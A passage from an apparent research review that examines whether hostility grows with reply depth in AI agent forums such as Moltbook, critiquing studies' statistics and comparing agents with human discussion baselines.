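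Each of these labels combines the votes of several people, so 1,000 labels require roughly 4,000 judgments. With only one rater per comment, the intervals are 1.53 times as wide for the same number of labels. Matching the original width would take about 2.3 times as many labels, but still fewer judgments in total. Using one rater per comment is therefore reasonable for estimating a depth slope, but a poor choice for the reply risk ratio, because single judgments also lower the ratio itself.

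The method also works for B, the change per level in the regression recommended earlier, because B is a weighted sum of the labels even when the regression includes baselines for threads and agents. The interval covers only the uncertainty about how raters would judge the comments in the collection. Assessing whether the same trend would appear in other threads or among other agents still requires clustering by thread and agent.

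Deep replies are so rare on Moltbook that raters could label all of them. Dube and colleagues' collection has about 2,000 comments at depth 3 or beyond. If raters also labeled a random sample of 2,000 direct comments, they could measure a hostile share of 5% among direct comments to within about 1 point. With these roughly 4,000 labels and no classifier, a researcher could estimate the average change per level between depth 1 and depth 3 in that collection to within about half a point.

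## Toxicity and reply depth in human discussions

Even if human labels confirm that toxicity on an agent forum rises with reply depth, the rise may not be peculiar to agents, because people quarrel in comment sections too. Human discussions can serve as a baseline. There is good evidence that longer human threads are more toxic and some experimental evidence that toxic comments cause more toxicity, but little evidence that human replies get more toxic with depth. Research on human discussions often mixes up these three claims.

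### Longer threads

Longer threads tended to be less toxic in only one of the 25 datasets that Avalle and colleagues studied, Usenet's politics group.

The same pattern appears on Twitter. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) collected 1.18 million conversations (58.5 million tweets) that started with tweets by or mentioning five news outlets or candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. They counted a tweet as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.531, a threshold they tuned on human labels. Larger conversations had a larger share of toxic tweets.

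Two other studies are less informative here because they count a conversation as toxic if it contains any toxic comment, and longer conversations are more likely to contain one by chance. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues, 2021) sampled 85,389 tweets and their direct replies within 48 hours. Toxic conversations averaged 5.19 tweets and the others 2.37, but the median was 2 in both groups, so a few very long conversations account for much of the difference in averages.

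In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) studied 124,757 conversations on GitHub, where programmers discuss bugs and proposed changes to code. A language model labelled each conversation, and the researchers reviewed the 1,874 that a second program had flagged as doubtful. The 946 conversations finally classed as toxic (0.76%) had a median of 4 comments, compared with 3 for the rest. In an earlier sample of 898 GitHub conversations, Imran and colleagues had found medians of 11 and 6, so the way researchers select threads can greatly exaggerate the relationship between toxicity and thread length.

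Long threads may be more toxic because divisive subjects attract more comments. In the four datasets where Avalle and colleagues could estimate users' political leanings from the news outlets they liked or shared, longer threads had participants with a wider spread of leanings. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, followed links to videos and images that people posted repeatedly on Reddit. The links that eventually drew the most discussion generally had more toxic comments from the first time someone posted them.

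Toxicity may also make threads longer. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click to view the comments (a relative increase of 18%). More readers presumably means more replies, but the experiment didn't measure replies.

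Neither explanation requires a thread to become more toxic as it goes on. Avalle and colleagues found mostly flat toxicity trends within long threads, with slopes from −0.012 to 0.015 and a median of 0.002. If position runs from 0 at the start of a thread to 1 at the end, as in their plots, the largest rise is 1.5 percentage points over a whole thread. They also found that toxicity was higher when comments arrived fastest than just before, in all datasets but one. Toxicity can therefore rise during a burst of activity in the middle of a thread without continuing to rise until the end.

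### Deeper replies

Saveski and colleagues found that conversations with deeper reply trees were more toxic, but these conversations also had more tweets (the correlation between depth and size was about 0.5). They described a tree's shape with the Wiener index, the average number of reply steps between two tweets in the same conversation. For example, a tweet with nine direct replies has an index of 1.8, while ten tweets in a single chain have an index of 3.7.

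Among conversations of similar size, those with a higher Wiener index were less toxic. This relationship held at all sizes in the election data, but in the news data it appeared only in the larger conversations. So for a given number of tweets, long exchanges were less toxic than many people replying to one tweet. The human-labelled news comments in the previous section fit this pattern, since their toxicity rises with thread size but falls slightly with depth. However, the Wiener index describes whole conversations, so it can't show whether the deep replies were less toxic.

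Shankaran and Sharma averaged toxicity scores at each comment level on Reddit, stopping at ten levels because only 26,958 of 758,519 branches went further. The average levelled off after about three levels, and they conclude that toxicity in a conversation fades within two or three. One set of their curves covers only posts that had crossed the toxicity threshold. Those curves would probably fall at first even if the posts had no influence on their replies, because posts chosen for high scores are usually followed by comments with more ordinary scores. In r/4chan, unlike the other communities, toxicity was high and declined steadily. The curves do not support the idea that toxicity keeps increasing with depth.

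The GitHub study seems to contradict this. GitHub has no threaded replies, so Rahman and colleagues used chains of mentions instead. If Ann mentions Bo in a comment and Bo mentions Cy in another, the chain has length 2.

| Longest chain of mentions | Conversations | Toxic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86,179 | 611 | 0.71% |
| 1 | 31,478 | 241 | 0.77% |
| 2 | 5,827 | 61 | 1.05% |
| 3 | 1,016 | 25 | 2.46% |
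| 4 or more | 257 | 8 | 3.11% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that deeper chains tend to be more toxic, but the table counts toxic conversations, not toxic comments at each depth. A chain of length 4 links five different commenters, so conversations with such a chain must be longer than the typical one, which has 3 comments. If every comment had a 0.2% chance of being toxic, 0.8% of conversations with 4 comments would contain a toxic one, compared with 3.0% of those with 15. Length alone could therefore produce the whole rise. The last row also contains only 8 toxic conversations, so the 95% interval for its rate is wide, from about 1.6% to 6.0%. Testing for a rise with depth would require labeling individual comments.

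### Toxic comments and the replies to them

Saveski and colleagues also examined 17.2 million tweet-reply pairs, excluding direct replies to the original tweet and self-replies. In the news data, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, compared with 18% of replies to other tweets. In the election data, the figures were 27% and 16%.

In the news data, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic if neither user followed the other, compared with 22% to 24% if at least one did. The share also fell as the two users followed more of the same accounts. This could be because people are more careful in front of shared acquaintances, or because people with similar views argue less.

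These pairs come from both calm and heated conversations, and that mix alone can produce a ratio above 1, even if posts don't influence their replies. Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) partly removed this problem in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, a study of 16.5 million posts on CNN.com. They used readers' reports of abuse ("flags") to identify bad posts. From each article's comments they randomly chose two branches, one that began with a flagged post and one that didn't, and ignored later posts by the people who started them. Of the remaining posts, 9.6% were flagged in the branches that began with a flagged post, compared with 5.9% in the others.

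Both branches are under the same article, so the gap can't come from the article. Part of it may come from the readers, since someone who reports the top post might then report the replies. Classifier labels don't have this problem if the classifier scores each text separately.

Salehabadi and colleagues report a more dramatic but less reliable result. When the first reply after a conversation's first toxic tweet was also toxic, 91% of the replies from then on were toxic on average, compared with 3% when it was not. They take this as support for the idea that hate begets hate. However, their regression covers all 12,999 conversations that had such a reply, including many in which it was the last one. In those, the measure can only have a value if it counts that reply itself, which makes it 100% if the reply was toxic and 0% if it was not. This arithmetic probably accounts for most of the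 difference.

### Experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested the causal claim with 667 paid participants, who read an article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton rather than Bernie Sanders. They saw either three troll comments or three harmless ones below the article. Each participant had to write at least one comment and could see earlier participants' comments. The researchers ran eight separate discussions for each condition so that one chance outburst would not determine the result.

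They also manipulated mood. Before the discussion, participants took a five-minute quiz with 15 questions, which was either easy or very hard, and were told that the average score was 8. Participants averaged 11.2 correct answers on the easy quiz and 1.9 on the hard one, and a questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz had put people in a worse mood. Two raters who didn't know which condition each comment came from then labelled the 791 comments.

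| Share of comments rated as trolling | Harmless first comments | Troll first comments |
|---|---|---|
| After the easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| After the hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Participants were randomly assigned to see different comments, so the difference is good evidence that the troll comments caused more trolling. Cheng and colleagues report this as a 68% increase in the odds, which is easy to mistake for a 68% increase in trolling. The share rose by 12 percentage points among participants in a good mood, a ratio of about 1.3, and by 19 points among those in a bad mood, a ratio of about 1.4. These ratios are somewhat lower than the 1.6 on CNN.com and Twitter, but the high starting shares of 35% and 49% limit how large they can be.

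The experiment counted irrelevant comments as "trolling", including a prediction that Ted Cruz would become president, so the effect on toxicity alone may differ. It also varied the first comments in a discussion, not the parent of each reply. A comment's position in the discussion had no significant effect on trolling. This fits the flat trends on other platforms, but 791 comments are too few to rule out a modest rise.

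Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether toxicity is contagious on real social media. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts, comments and replies with a Detoxify score above 0.3 from a randomly chosen group of participants. The average toxicity of what this group saw was 73% lower than in the control group. The average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

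This is the best evidence here that toxicity spreads outside a laboratory-like setting. But hiding a toxic comment also prevents users from replying to it. They may have been just as ready to quarrel but found fewer quarrels to join, or they may have become more polite in general. An average over everything they wrote can't separate these effects. The distinction matters for agents because many of them keep no memory between visits, so they can react to a hostile parent comment but can hardly carry that hostility into another thread.

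A third experiment had more mixed results. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a platform replaced users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49% less of it, and those with the greatest interest in it shared 34% fewer toxic posts. Users who would normally have seen about 10 toxic posts a month saw 3 more, but did not share more of them. This may mean toxicity spreads mainly among people who already like it. However, three extra posts a month is little added exposure, and sharing a post is very different from writing an angry reply.

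### Contagion without a rising curve

Even if a toxic parent really does cause toxic replies, toxicity need not keep rising with depth. Suppose the percentages for Twitter news conversations were entirely causal, only the parent mattered, and toxic and harmless comments received equally many replies. If s is the toxic share at one depth, the share at the next depth is:

next share = 0.30 × s + 0.18 × (1 − s) = 0.18 + 0.12 × s

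If the share is 5% at depth 1, it rises to 18.6% at depth 2, 20.2% at depth 3 and 20.4% at depth 4, then stays at about 20.5%. If it starts at 60%, it falls to 25.2% at depth 2 and 21.0% at depth 3, approaching the same level. Each step removes 88% of the remaining difference because the two reply rates differ by only 12 percentage points.

Contagion of this strength would therefore change toxicity over the first few levels at most, and the curve would be flat after that. The Reddit curves have roughly this shape, although other explanations fit them too. So a flat depth curve on an agent forum wouldn't rule out contagion, and a large reply risk ratio wouldn't establish that long exchanges keep getting worse.

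A longer rise is possible if replies respond to everything above them. In CNN.com branches, Cheng and colleagues found that a fifth post by someone new to the branch was flagged 2% of the time if none of the first four posts had been flagged, 7% if one had, and 49% if all four had. If the earlier posts caused this increase, several bad posts in a row could push a branch into lasting hostility. But a branch whose first four posts are all flagged was probably heated from the start, so the 49% greatly overstates the effect of those posts.

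Toxicity appears to accumulate more weakly in the Reddit data. When Shankaran and Sharma predicted a reply's toxicity from the five comments above it, the coefficients were 0.114 for the parent and 0.097, 0.032, 0.046 and 0.025 for the comments above that, which add up to 0.31. Toxicity would keep growing in such a model only if the sum were at least 1, so here too it would settle after a few levels.

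### Why a Reddit-wide average fails

To judge whether agents are unusually hostile, it is tempting to take one toxicity rate for Reddit and compare it with the rate on the agent forum. The answer would depend almost entirely on which parts of Reddit went into the average. Avalle and colleagues used the same classifier and threshold for all of these communities:

| Community | Toxic comments |
|---|---|
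| Reddit, r/science | 1% |
| Reddit, r/VaccineDebate | 4% |
| Reddit, r/conspiracy | 7% |
| Reddit, r/news | 9% |
| Voat, news | 19% |

An agent forum with a toxicity rate of 5% would be five times as toxic as r/science, about half as toxic as r/news and a quarter as toxic as Voat's news section. Voat, which allowed much offensive content that other sites prohibited, had news discussions twice as toxic as Reddit's, so matching the topic isn't enough when choosing a human forum for comparison.

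Researchers also cannot guess which topics are hostile, because a topic's hostility on one forum is a poor guide to its hostility on another. On CNN.com, readers flagged close to 4% of posts in the health, sport and world news sections but only about 2% in politics and technology. But on the early Moltbook, politics was among the most toxic topics.

Removed comments can distort the baseline even more. The CNN.com data included posts that moderators had deleted, and readers had flagged 3.5% of all posts. Moderators deleted 79% of the flagged posts but only 21% of the others. If a researcher had collected only the surviving posts, the flagged share would have been:

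(3.5% × 0.21) / (3.5% × 0.21 + 96.5% × 0.79) = 1.0%

The same discussions would have appeared less than a third as hostile. If moderation also varies with depth, it can make hostility appear to change with depth when it doesn't. Suppose 10% of comments are hostile at every depth, and moderators remove 80% of the hostile ones at depth 1 but only 40% at depth 4, where fewer people look. Among the surviving comments, 2.2% are hostile at depth 1 and 6.3% at depth 4.

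The rate also depends on the period and on who is writing. Blumer and Kleinberg found that before about 2013, users of Reddit and Wikipedia tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, while later users tended to become more toxic. The most active users were the most toxic on Reddit but the least toxic on Wikipedia. A baseline with many occasional users may therefore be more or less toxic than one dominated by regulars, depending on the site.

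### Building a matched baseline

For a fair human baseline, researchers should run the same version of the same classifier on texts by agents and humans, with the same threshold and the same amount of context. Published human rates can't serve as this baseline because they come from different classifiers, thresholds and versions of Perspective. Researchers should also audit the classifier on both groups with human labels, as described in the previous section.

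The next step is to give the human comments the same mix of topics, depths and thread sizes as the agents' comments. Researchers can sort both sets into groups by these features and then calculate:

matched human rate = Σ (share of agent comments in the group × hostile share of human comments in the group)

Here is an invented example with two topics and two ranges of depth. To keep it short, it leaves out thread size.

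| Group | Agent comments | Human comments | Hostile share, humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, depth 1 | 70% | 20% | 2% |
| Technology, depth 2 or more | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Politics, depth 1 | 23% | 20% | 10% |
| Politics, depth 2 or more | 2% | 40% | 12% |

If 5% of the agents' comments are hostile, the agents are more hostile than people, whose rate is 4.0% when matched for topic and depth. Comparing the agents with the plain human average of 7.6% would make them seem more civil than people, because most of the human comments were about politics and most of the agents' comments were about technology.

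If hostility attracts replies, it partly determines a thread's final size, so matching on final size can hide a real difference in hostility. Researchers can avoid this by matching on the number of comments already in the thread when each reply arrived. They can then repeat the analysis with final size to check whether the choice changes the result.

Matching whole threads is better for comparing depth slopes, because breaking threads up would destroy the within-thread comparisons. For each agent thread, the researcher draws a human thread with the same topic, a similar number of comments and the same maximum depth. The regression recommended earlier then gives each group's B, the change per level from depth 1 onwards. If B is 0.6 ± 0.5 points per level for agents and −0.1 ± 0.2 for humans, the difference is 0.7, with a margin of √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54. The resulting interval, 0.16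 to 1.24, would be evidence that hostility rises faster with depth among agents. This formula assumes that the two estimates are independent and each margin allows for clustering.

The reply risk ratio has to cover the same kinds of pairs for agents and humans. Saveski and colleagues left out direct replies to the original tweet, but about 95% of Moltbook comments are direct replies to a post. Comparing a ratio for all Moltbook comments with their ratio of about 1.65 would mix the difference between agents and humans with the difference between replies to posts and replies to comments.

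Moderation is the hardest feature to match. Researchers should find out what the agent forum removes and choose human communities with similar rules. They should also collect both sets of comments at the same age, such as one hour after posting, before moderators have removed much. If only older archives are available, they can count the removed comments at each depth and calculate the result twice, once assuming all of them were hostile and once assuming none were. When a parent comment is missing, its replies should stay in the depth analysis if their position in the thread is known, but they can't be used to calculate the reply risk ratio.

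Some agent threads, such as complaints about losing one's memory between visits, will have no human match. Matching them to a loosely related human topic would make the baseline look more complete than it is. It is better to exclude them from the comparison and report their share of the agents' comments.

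## Hostility from parent to reply in agent threads

Two studies of Moltbook compared replies with the parent texts they answer. In both, negative or hostile parents have more replies of the same kind than other parents do, although most of their replies are of a different kind. Neither study shows that the parent causes the difference. The studies' numbers are much closer than their conclusions suggest. Ben chaabane and colleagues conclude that replies neutralise negativity, while *MoltNet* describes conflict as contagious.

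### Do replies neutralise negativity?

Ben Chaabane and colleagues used the sentiment model that agreed best with human labels to label 2,894,804 posts and 1,479,965 comments from January 27 to May 6, 2026 as negative, neutral or positive. They then paired each comment with the post or comment it answered. For the last row of the table, they shuffled the labels of the replies.

| Parent | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
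|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, reply labels shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

The researchers expected fewer than half of the replies to negative parents to be negative, more than half to be neutral, and positive replies to negative parents to be more common than negative replies to positive parents. All three expectations were correct, the last by a ratio of 1.50. But they would also hold in a forum where agents never read what they were answering. With shuffled labels, which simulate this, 19.6% of replies are negative, 53.7% are neutral, and the ratio is 1.37 (26.7 to 19.6).

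Human forums would also pass the test of having fewer than half negative replies if the test counted toxic replies instead. In the Twitter and Reddit data discussed earlier, at most about 30% of replies to toxic texts were toxic.

The comparison with the shuffled row is more informative. Among replies to negative parents, the negative share is 10.1 percentage points higher than expected by chance, the positive share is 9.7 points lower, and the neutral share is 0.4 points lower. The extra negative replies therefore mostly replace positive ones.

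The reply risk ratio requires the negative share among replies to neutral and positive parents, which the study doesn't give but which can be calculated from the table. The first three rows, weighted by how common each kind of parent is, must average to the shuffled row. They do so only if about 23% of parents are negative, 65% neutral and 11% positive, counting a parent once for each reply. The negative share among replies to neutral and positive parents is then 16.5%, and the ratio is 29.7 / 16.5, or 1.8.

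The same calculation is further evidence against neutralisation, since about 65% of parents are neutral but only 54% of replies are. Replies are also friendlier overall than the texts they answer. The positive share rises from 11% of parents to 27% of replies, and the negative share falls from 23% to 20%.

Negative posts also received more comments, averaging 1.54, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts. Some of this gap may come from automated posts. *MoltNet* found that 57.2% of the posts in its data were computer-readable commands for trading a token called mbc-20. A sentiment model would probably label these commands neutral, and few agents would have reason to answer them. If half the neutral posts were such commands and had no comments, the other neutral posts would average about 0.86 comments, and the ratio would fall from 3.6 to 1.8.

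### Later replies are less positive

Ben Chaabane and colleagues also conclude from a comparison of "first" and "later" replies that reply chains become more neutral with depth.

| | Number | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First replies | 1,290,524 | 19.56% | 52.75% | 27.69% |
| Later replies | 189,441 | 19.92% | 60.92% | 19.17% |

Later replies are more often neutral because fewer of them are positive, while the negative share stays almost the same. Among replies that are not neutral, the negative share rises from 41% to 51%, so leaving out the neutral replies could make the conversation seem to grow more hostile when it mainly becomes less friendly. One possible reason is that agents welcome a newcomer or praise a post once, directly beneath it, and don't repeat this further down.

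The study never defines "later", but first and later replies together make up all comments. "First" can't mean each agent's first comment, because only 20,309 agents commented. If it meant the first comment under each post, 1.29 million posts would have 1.48 million comments, or 1.15 each, which is hard to reconcile with the eight per post that Dube and colleagues found. Most likely, first replies are direct comments on posts and later replies answer other comments.

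If so, the negative share rises by 0.36 percentage points between depth 1 and the deeper levels. The margin of error is about ±0.19 points if all comments are treated as independent, but a design effect above 3.5 would make the rise indistinguishable from zero. Even with a design effect of 50, the margin would be about ±1.4 points, so a rise of several points in this pooled comparison is unlikely. The comparison can't rule out a rise within threads, because different threads reach different depths, and the check of the sentiment model did not test whether its errors change with depth.

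The two tables also show that agents answer comments differently from posts. In the first table, at most 55.6% of the replies to any kind of parent are neutral. Yet 60.9% of later replies are neutral, which no mix of parents could produce at the first table's percentages. The first table mostly describes comments on posts, which outnumber later replies by almost seven to one. A study of escalation needs a separate table for replies to comments, since that is where a quarrel between agents would develop.

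### Why negative sentiment is a poor stand-in for hostility

A text can be negative without being hostile to anyone. Suppose an agent writes "My server leaked its keys and I lost a week of work", and another replies "That is a terrible vulnerability, change every key now." A sentiment model could reasonably label both negative, and the pair would then count as negativity passing from parent to reply, although the second agent is trying to help.

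Such cases are probably common on Moltbook. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a sentiment model and an emotion model to about 106,000 English posts from the site's first days in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. The sentiment model labelled 9.94% of posts negative, but the emotion model labelled only 1.59% angry and 0.33% disgusted. Even if every angry or disgusted post was also labelled negative, at least four in five negative posts were labelled neither angry nor disgusted.

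Negative posts and angry posts are also most common in different themes. Of the six themes, security had the largest share of negative posts, at 12.5%, but only 1.55% of its posts were angry, slightly below the average for all posts. Posts about consciousness and identity were less often negative, at 10.8%, but had the largest angry share, at 2.07%. Li and colleagues found that frequent words in security posts, such as those about attacks and vulnerabilities, tended to appear in negative posts. If threads about security breaches ran deeper than others, negative sentiment would rise with depth even if every agent remained polite.

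Sentiment models can also miss politely worded hostility, as in the first of the four test comments above. An association between parent and reply sentiment is therefore only weak evidence about contempt, conflict or stance toward humans.

### Conflict after conflict

*MoltNet* comes closer to measuring hostility. It used GPT-5.1-nano to label posts and comments from Moltbook's first month. A text counted as conflict only if it contained "confrontational, insulting, or offensive language directed toward someone else", so disagreement alone did not count. This is close to the codebook's definition of conflict.

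Conflict appeared in 3.6% of comments under posts without conflict and 13.7% of comments under conflictual posts. Among comments that followed an early comment, 11.1% were conflictual if the early comment contained no conflict and 25.9% if it did.

The 3.6% and 11.1% figures come from different sets of threads, so the increase does not necessarily show escalation further down the thread. A post needs only one comment to be included in the first comparison. The second includes only threads where something follows an early comment, which excludes many quiet threads and may favour quarrelsome ones.

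The model labeled each text without seeing its parent, which avoids the possible contrast effect described earlier. But language models tend to flag "you" as hostile, which could still inflate the figures, especially for replies to other commenters.

The researchers checked their language model, but on a different task, which was judging whether groups of similar posts followed a community norm. They compared its answers with the fixed code in every mbc-20 post, which a simple text search can find. The model described groups as mbc-20 posts almost exactly when they contained the code. This is good evidence that it can recognise a rigid template, but not that it can distinguish an insult from blunt criticism.

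When conflict is this rare, the model's mistakes can change the ratio a great deal. If the model catches all conflict but also flags 3% of harmless comments under both kinds of post, the true shares would be about 0.6% under ordinary posts and 11% under conflictual ones, and the ratio would be about 18 instead of 3.8. If it makes most of its mistakes under conflictual posts, where commenters may write more bluntly or quote the insult, the true ratio would be lower than 3.8. Having people label a few hundred comments from each group would help show which case is closer to the truth.

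*MoltNet* also found that most conflictual comments received no reply and that the replies they did get were mostly neutral, and it concludes that agents disengage from hostility instead of escalating it. But most comments on Moltbook receive no reply, whatever their tone. In Dube and colleagues' collection, only 5.3% of comments answer another comment, so at most 5.3% of comments received one. Showing that agents avoid conflict would require comparing how often conflictual and harmless comments get replies, and *MoltNet* gives only the figures for conflictual ones.

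Conflict can also be both rare and contagious when few comments receive replies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conflictual comments receive one reply each, and 13 of those replies are conflictual. Only 1.3% of the conflictual comments lead to a conflictual reply, yet 26% of the replies are conflictual. The 1.3% measures how often quarrels continue, but a reply risk ratio uses the 26%.

### Two conclusions about the same pattern

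The studies measured different things, so comparing their ratios can't show whether negativity or conflict spreads more easily. Both found a clear association, but in both, most texts that followed a negative or conflictual one didn't share its label.

| Measure | After a negative or conflictual text | After other texts | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment, parent to reply | 29.7% | 16.5% | 1.8 | 13.2 points |
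| Conflict, post to comments | 13.7% | 3.6% | 3.8 | 10.1 points |
| Conflict, early comment to what follows | 25.9% | 11.1% | 2.3 | 14.8 points |

"Neutralisation" describes the 70% to 86% of replies that do not share the label, and "contagion" describes the difference between the two columns of percentages, so the two terms do not contradict each other. The differences of 10 to 15 points are similar to the 12 points in the Twitter news conversations. As calculated for those conversations, a difference of this size would make hostility settle after a few levels, even if it were entirely causal.

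Dube and colleagues' results for emotions can be misread in the same way. Among non-neutral comments on angry posts, only 15.7% were angry and 40.7% were fearful. Dube and colleagues describe this as weak alignment for anger and call fear an attractor. However, anger, disgust and sadness together make up only 16.2% of all non-neutral texts. If a third of those are angry, anger is about three times as common after an angry post as it is overall. Fear follows fear in 47.8% of cases, but 43.0% of all non-neutral comments are fearful, so fear, the supposed attractor, has one of the weakest associations between post and comment.

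### Shared subjects and repeated authors

The associations may come from the subject of the thread, as in the earlier example of calm and heated threads. Suppose 10% of posts are about divisive subjects, where 23% of all posts and comments are conflictual, and the rest are about calm subjects, where 2% are. Suppose also that comments don't respond to the tone of the post, and that every post gets the same number of comments. Conflictual posts are mostly about the divisive subjects, so 13.8% of the comments beneath them are conflictual, compared with 3.7% beneath other posts. These are almost exactly *MoltNet*'s figures, even though posts in this example have no influence on comments. The differences between subjects on Moltbook are large enough to make this explanation plausible.

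The shuffle test in the sentiment study can't rule out this explanation, because Ben chaabane and colleagues shuffled labels across all replies, which breaks up shared subjects along with any influence. Their data also suggest common causes. The average sentiment of a day's posts correlated at 0.55 with that of the same day's comments and at 0.54 with that of the next day's. They take the lack of a stronger next-day link as evidence against delayed contagion. But one would also expect nearly equal correlations if the site's subjects or active agents changed slowly, making posts and comments more negative in some weeks than in others.

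Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that toxic comments depend little on the post. They labeled 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments on the five-level scale, then calculated, for each label, how often a comment's post had the same label. Toxic comments matched their posts 29.8% of the time, and Safe comments 61.0%. But common labels match more often by chance, so each figure should be compared with how common the label is.

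| Label | Share of all texts | Comments whose post has the same label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39.2% | 61.0% | 1.6 |
| Edgy | 33.3% | 59.2% | 1.8 |
| Toxic | 3.1% | 29.8% | 9.5 |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 38.9% | 2.2 |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 19.9% | 2.8 |

On this comparison, Toxic comments are the most strongly associated with their posts. The ratio is approximate because Toxic posts may attract more comments than others, but the association would disappear only if about 30% of all comments were under Toxic posts.

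This doesn't show that toxic posts provoke toxic comments, because the labels seem to depend on the subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues converted each of 44,376 labelled posts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They found 20 typical points for each label, then gave every other text the label of its nearest point. A comment on the same subject as its post will often be nearest to the same point and so get the same label, even if one is furious and the other calm.

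The results for politics suggest that this happened. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, which has the same number of labelled posts, 40% of political posts were Safe. After Zerhoudi and colleagues extended the labels, only 0.22% of political texts were Safe. The method probably learned to treat political vocabulary as a sign that a text is not Safe, since calm political discussion is unlikely to have almost vanished from Moltbook. Most of the Toxic posts in the earlier study also appeared in a single hour, so the method may label some texts Toxic just because they resemble the slogans from that hour.

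The data on authors provides better evidence for their view. Ten of the 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of all texts labelled Toxic, Manipulative or Malicious. For seven of these ten, 22% to 26% of comments were on the same topic as the post, compared with an average of 53% for all authors. An agent that pastes the same abuse beneath any post adds hostile replies to both harmless and hostile parents. This pulls the reply risk ratio towards 1 and can hide a real influence of hostile parents on replies.

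Agents that seek out hostile threads have the opposite effect. In the sentiment study, the negative share among replies to negative parents fell from 29.7% to 23.5% when the most active 10% of agents were removed. The association may be weaker without those agents, or they may just be more negative everywhere. The study can't distinguish the two because it doesn't give the overall negative share for the remaining agents.

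Hashemi and Macy found less separation between toxic and non-toxic accounts in Chirper.ai's follower network than on Twitter. This suggests that hostile agents are less drawn to each other than hostile people are, but agents can reply to accounts they don't follow.

### Changing what an agent reads

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment similar to the parent swap proposed earlier. Several agents discuss a post, and the researchers make the first responder either toxic or neutral, leaving everything else unchanged. The effect for a given post is:

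effect = mean toxicity of the other agents' messages after a toxic first responder − the same mean after a neutral first responder

Leaving out the first responder's own messages matters because they would raise the mean even if nobody reacted to them. The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, which may give a high score to a reply that repeats an insult to object to it. Such replies could add to the measured effect, so human raters should check some of the high-scoring replies.

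*AI-human hybrid conversations*, from November 2026, includes a rougher test of what happens when agents read human comments. The researchers had GPT-5.2 agents add 15 comments to each of 120 Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, relationships and technology. Some agents had no persona, while others had one based on the writing style, age and gender of real Reddit users. The agents started with either the post alone or the post plus 5, 15 or 25 human comments, depending on the run.

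The researchers compared the results with the original human threads and with 485 Moltbook threads on the same four broad subjects. Toxicity is the mean Detoxify score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and sentiment ranges from −1 to 1.

| | Human Reddit | Agents with personas | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 48,315 | 7,200 | 12,701 |
| Mean toxicity | 0.108 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Mean sentiment | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

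On average, human comments scored about three times as high for toxicity as comments by agents with personas and eight times as high as comments on Moltbook. The comparison between humans and agents with personas is fairly strong because both commented on the same posts. The comparison with Moltbook is weaker because a "technology" thread may be about agents' memory files on Moltbook and a broken graphics card on Reddit. The human threads also had at least 50 comments each, and longer human threads tend to be more toxic. Finally, agents may get low Detoxify scores mainly because they rarely swear, so a low score doesn't rule out polite contempt for humans.

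A low average also doesn't show whether toxicity grows within a thread. The runs with different numbers of human comments are more useful for that. Agents that started with 25 human comments scored 0.012 higher for toxicity than agents that started with only the post, whether or not they had personas. The difference was statistically significant for agents without personas (p = 0.024) and just short of significant for agents with them (p = 0.054).

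The researchers correctly emphasise that this is small compared with the gap between agents and humans. However, agents without personas had an average toxicity of only 0.028, so for them an increase of 0.012 is substantial. Because the posts were the same in both cases, the human comments must have caused any real increase, perhaps as much through their slang and swearing as through their hostility. Replacing the toxic comments among the 25 with civil ones on the same subject would show how much of the increase comes from toxicity.

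## The effect of prompts and instruction files on tone

An agent may write a hostile reply because of its instructions, whatever the parent comment says. This is a bigger problem on Moltbook than on a human forum because so many agents start from the same text. Simon Willison wrote on his weblog, when the site had about 33,000 agents, that the add-on operators install includes two shared files. The file skill.md describes what agents can do on the site, and heartbeat.md is the checklist for each visit.

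### How a shared instruction can imitate escalation

Suppose every agent on a forum follows the instruction "Point out a weakness in the text you are answering." Every comment then disagrees with its parent, so the share of disagreeing comments is 100% at every depth, and the curve is flat after the step from post to comments. A chain of four replies will still look like a growing quarrel because it contains four disagreements.

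A small change to the instruction makes the curve rise. Suppose it is now "Point out a weakness in each text above yours in the chain." An agent at depth 1 has one text to criticise, while an agent at depth 4 has four. If each criticism independently has a 3% chance of being harsh enough to make the comment hostile, the shares are:

| Depth | Texts to criticise | Hostile comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0% |
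| 2 | 2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 8.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 11.5% |

Hostility rises by almost 3 percentage points with each level of reply depth, even though the agents would criticise a chain of polite comments just as harshly. Baselines for each thread and agent would not remove this rise, because it occurs within threads and within each agent's own replies. A shuffle test would correctly show that the rise isn't due to chance. To find the cause, a researcher has to know the instruction, or change either the instruction or the comments the agents read.

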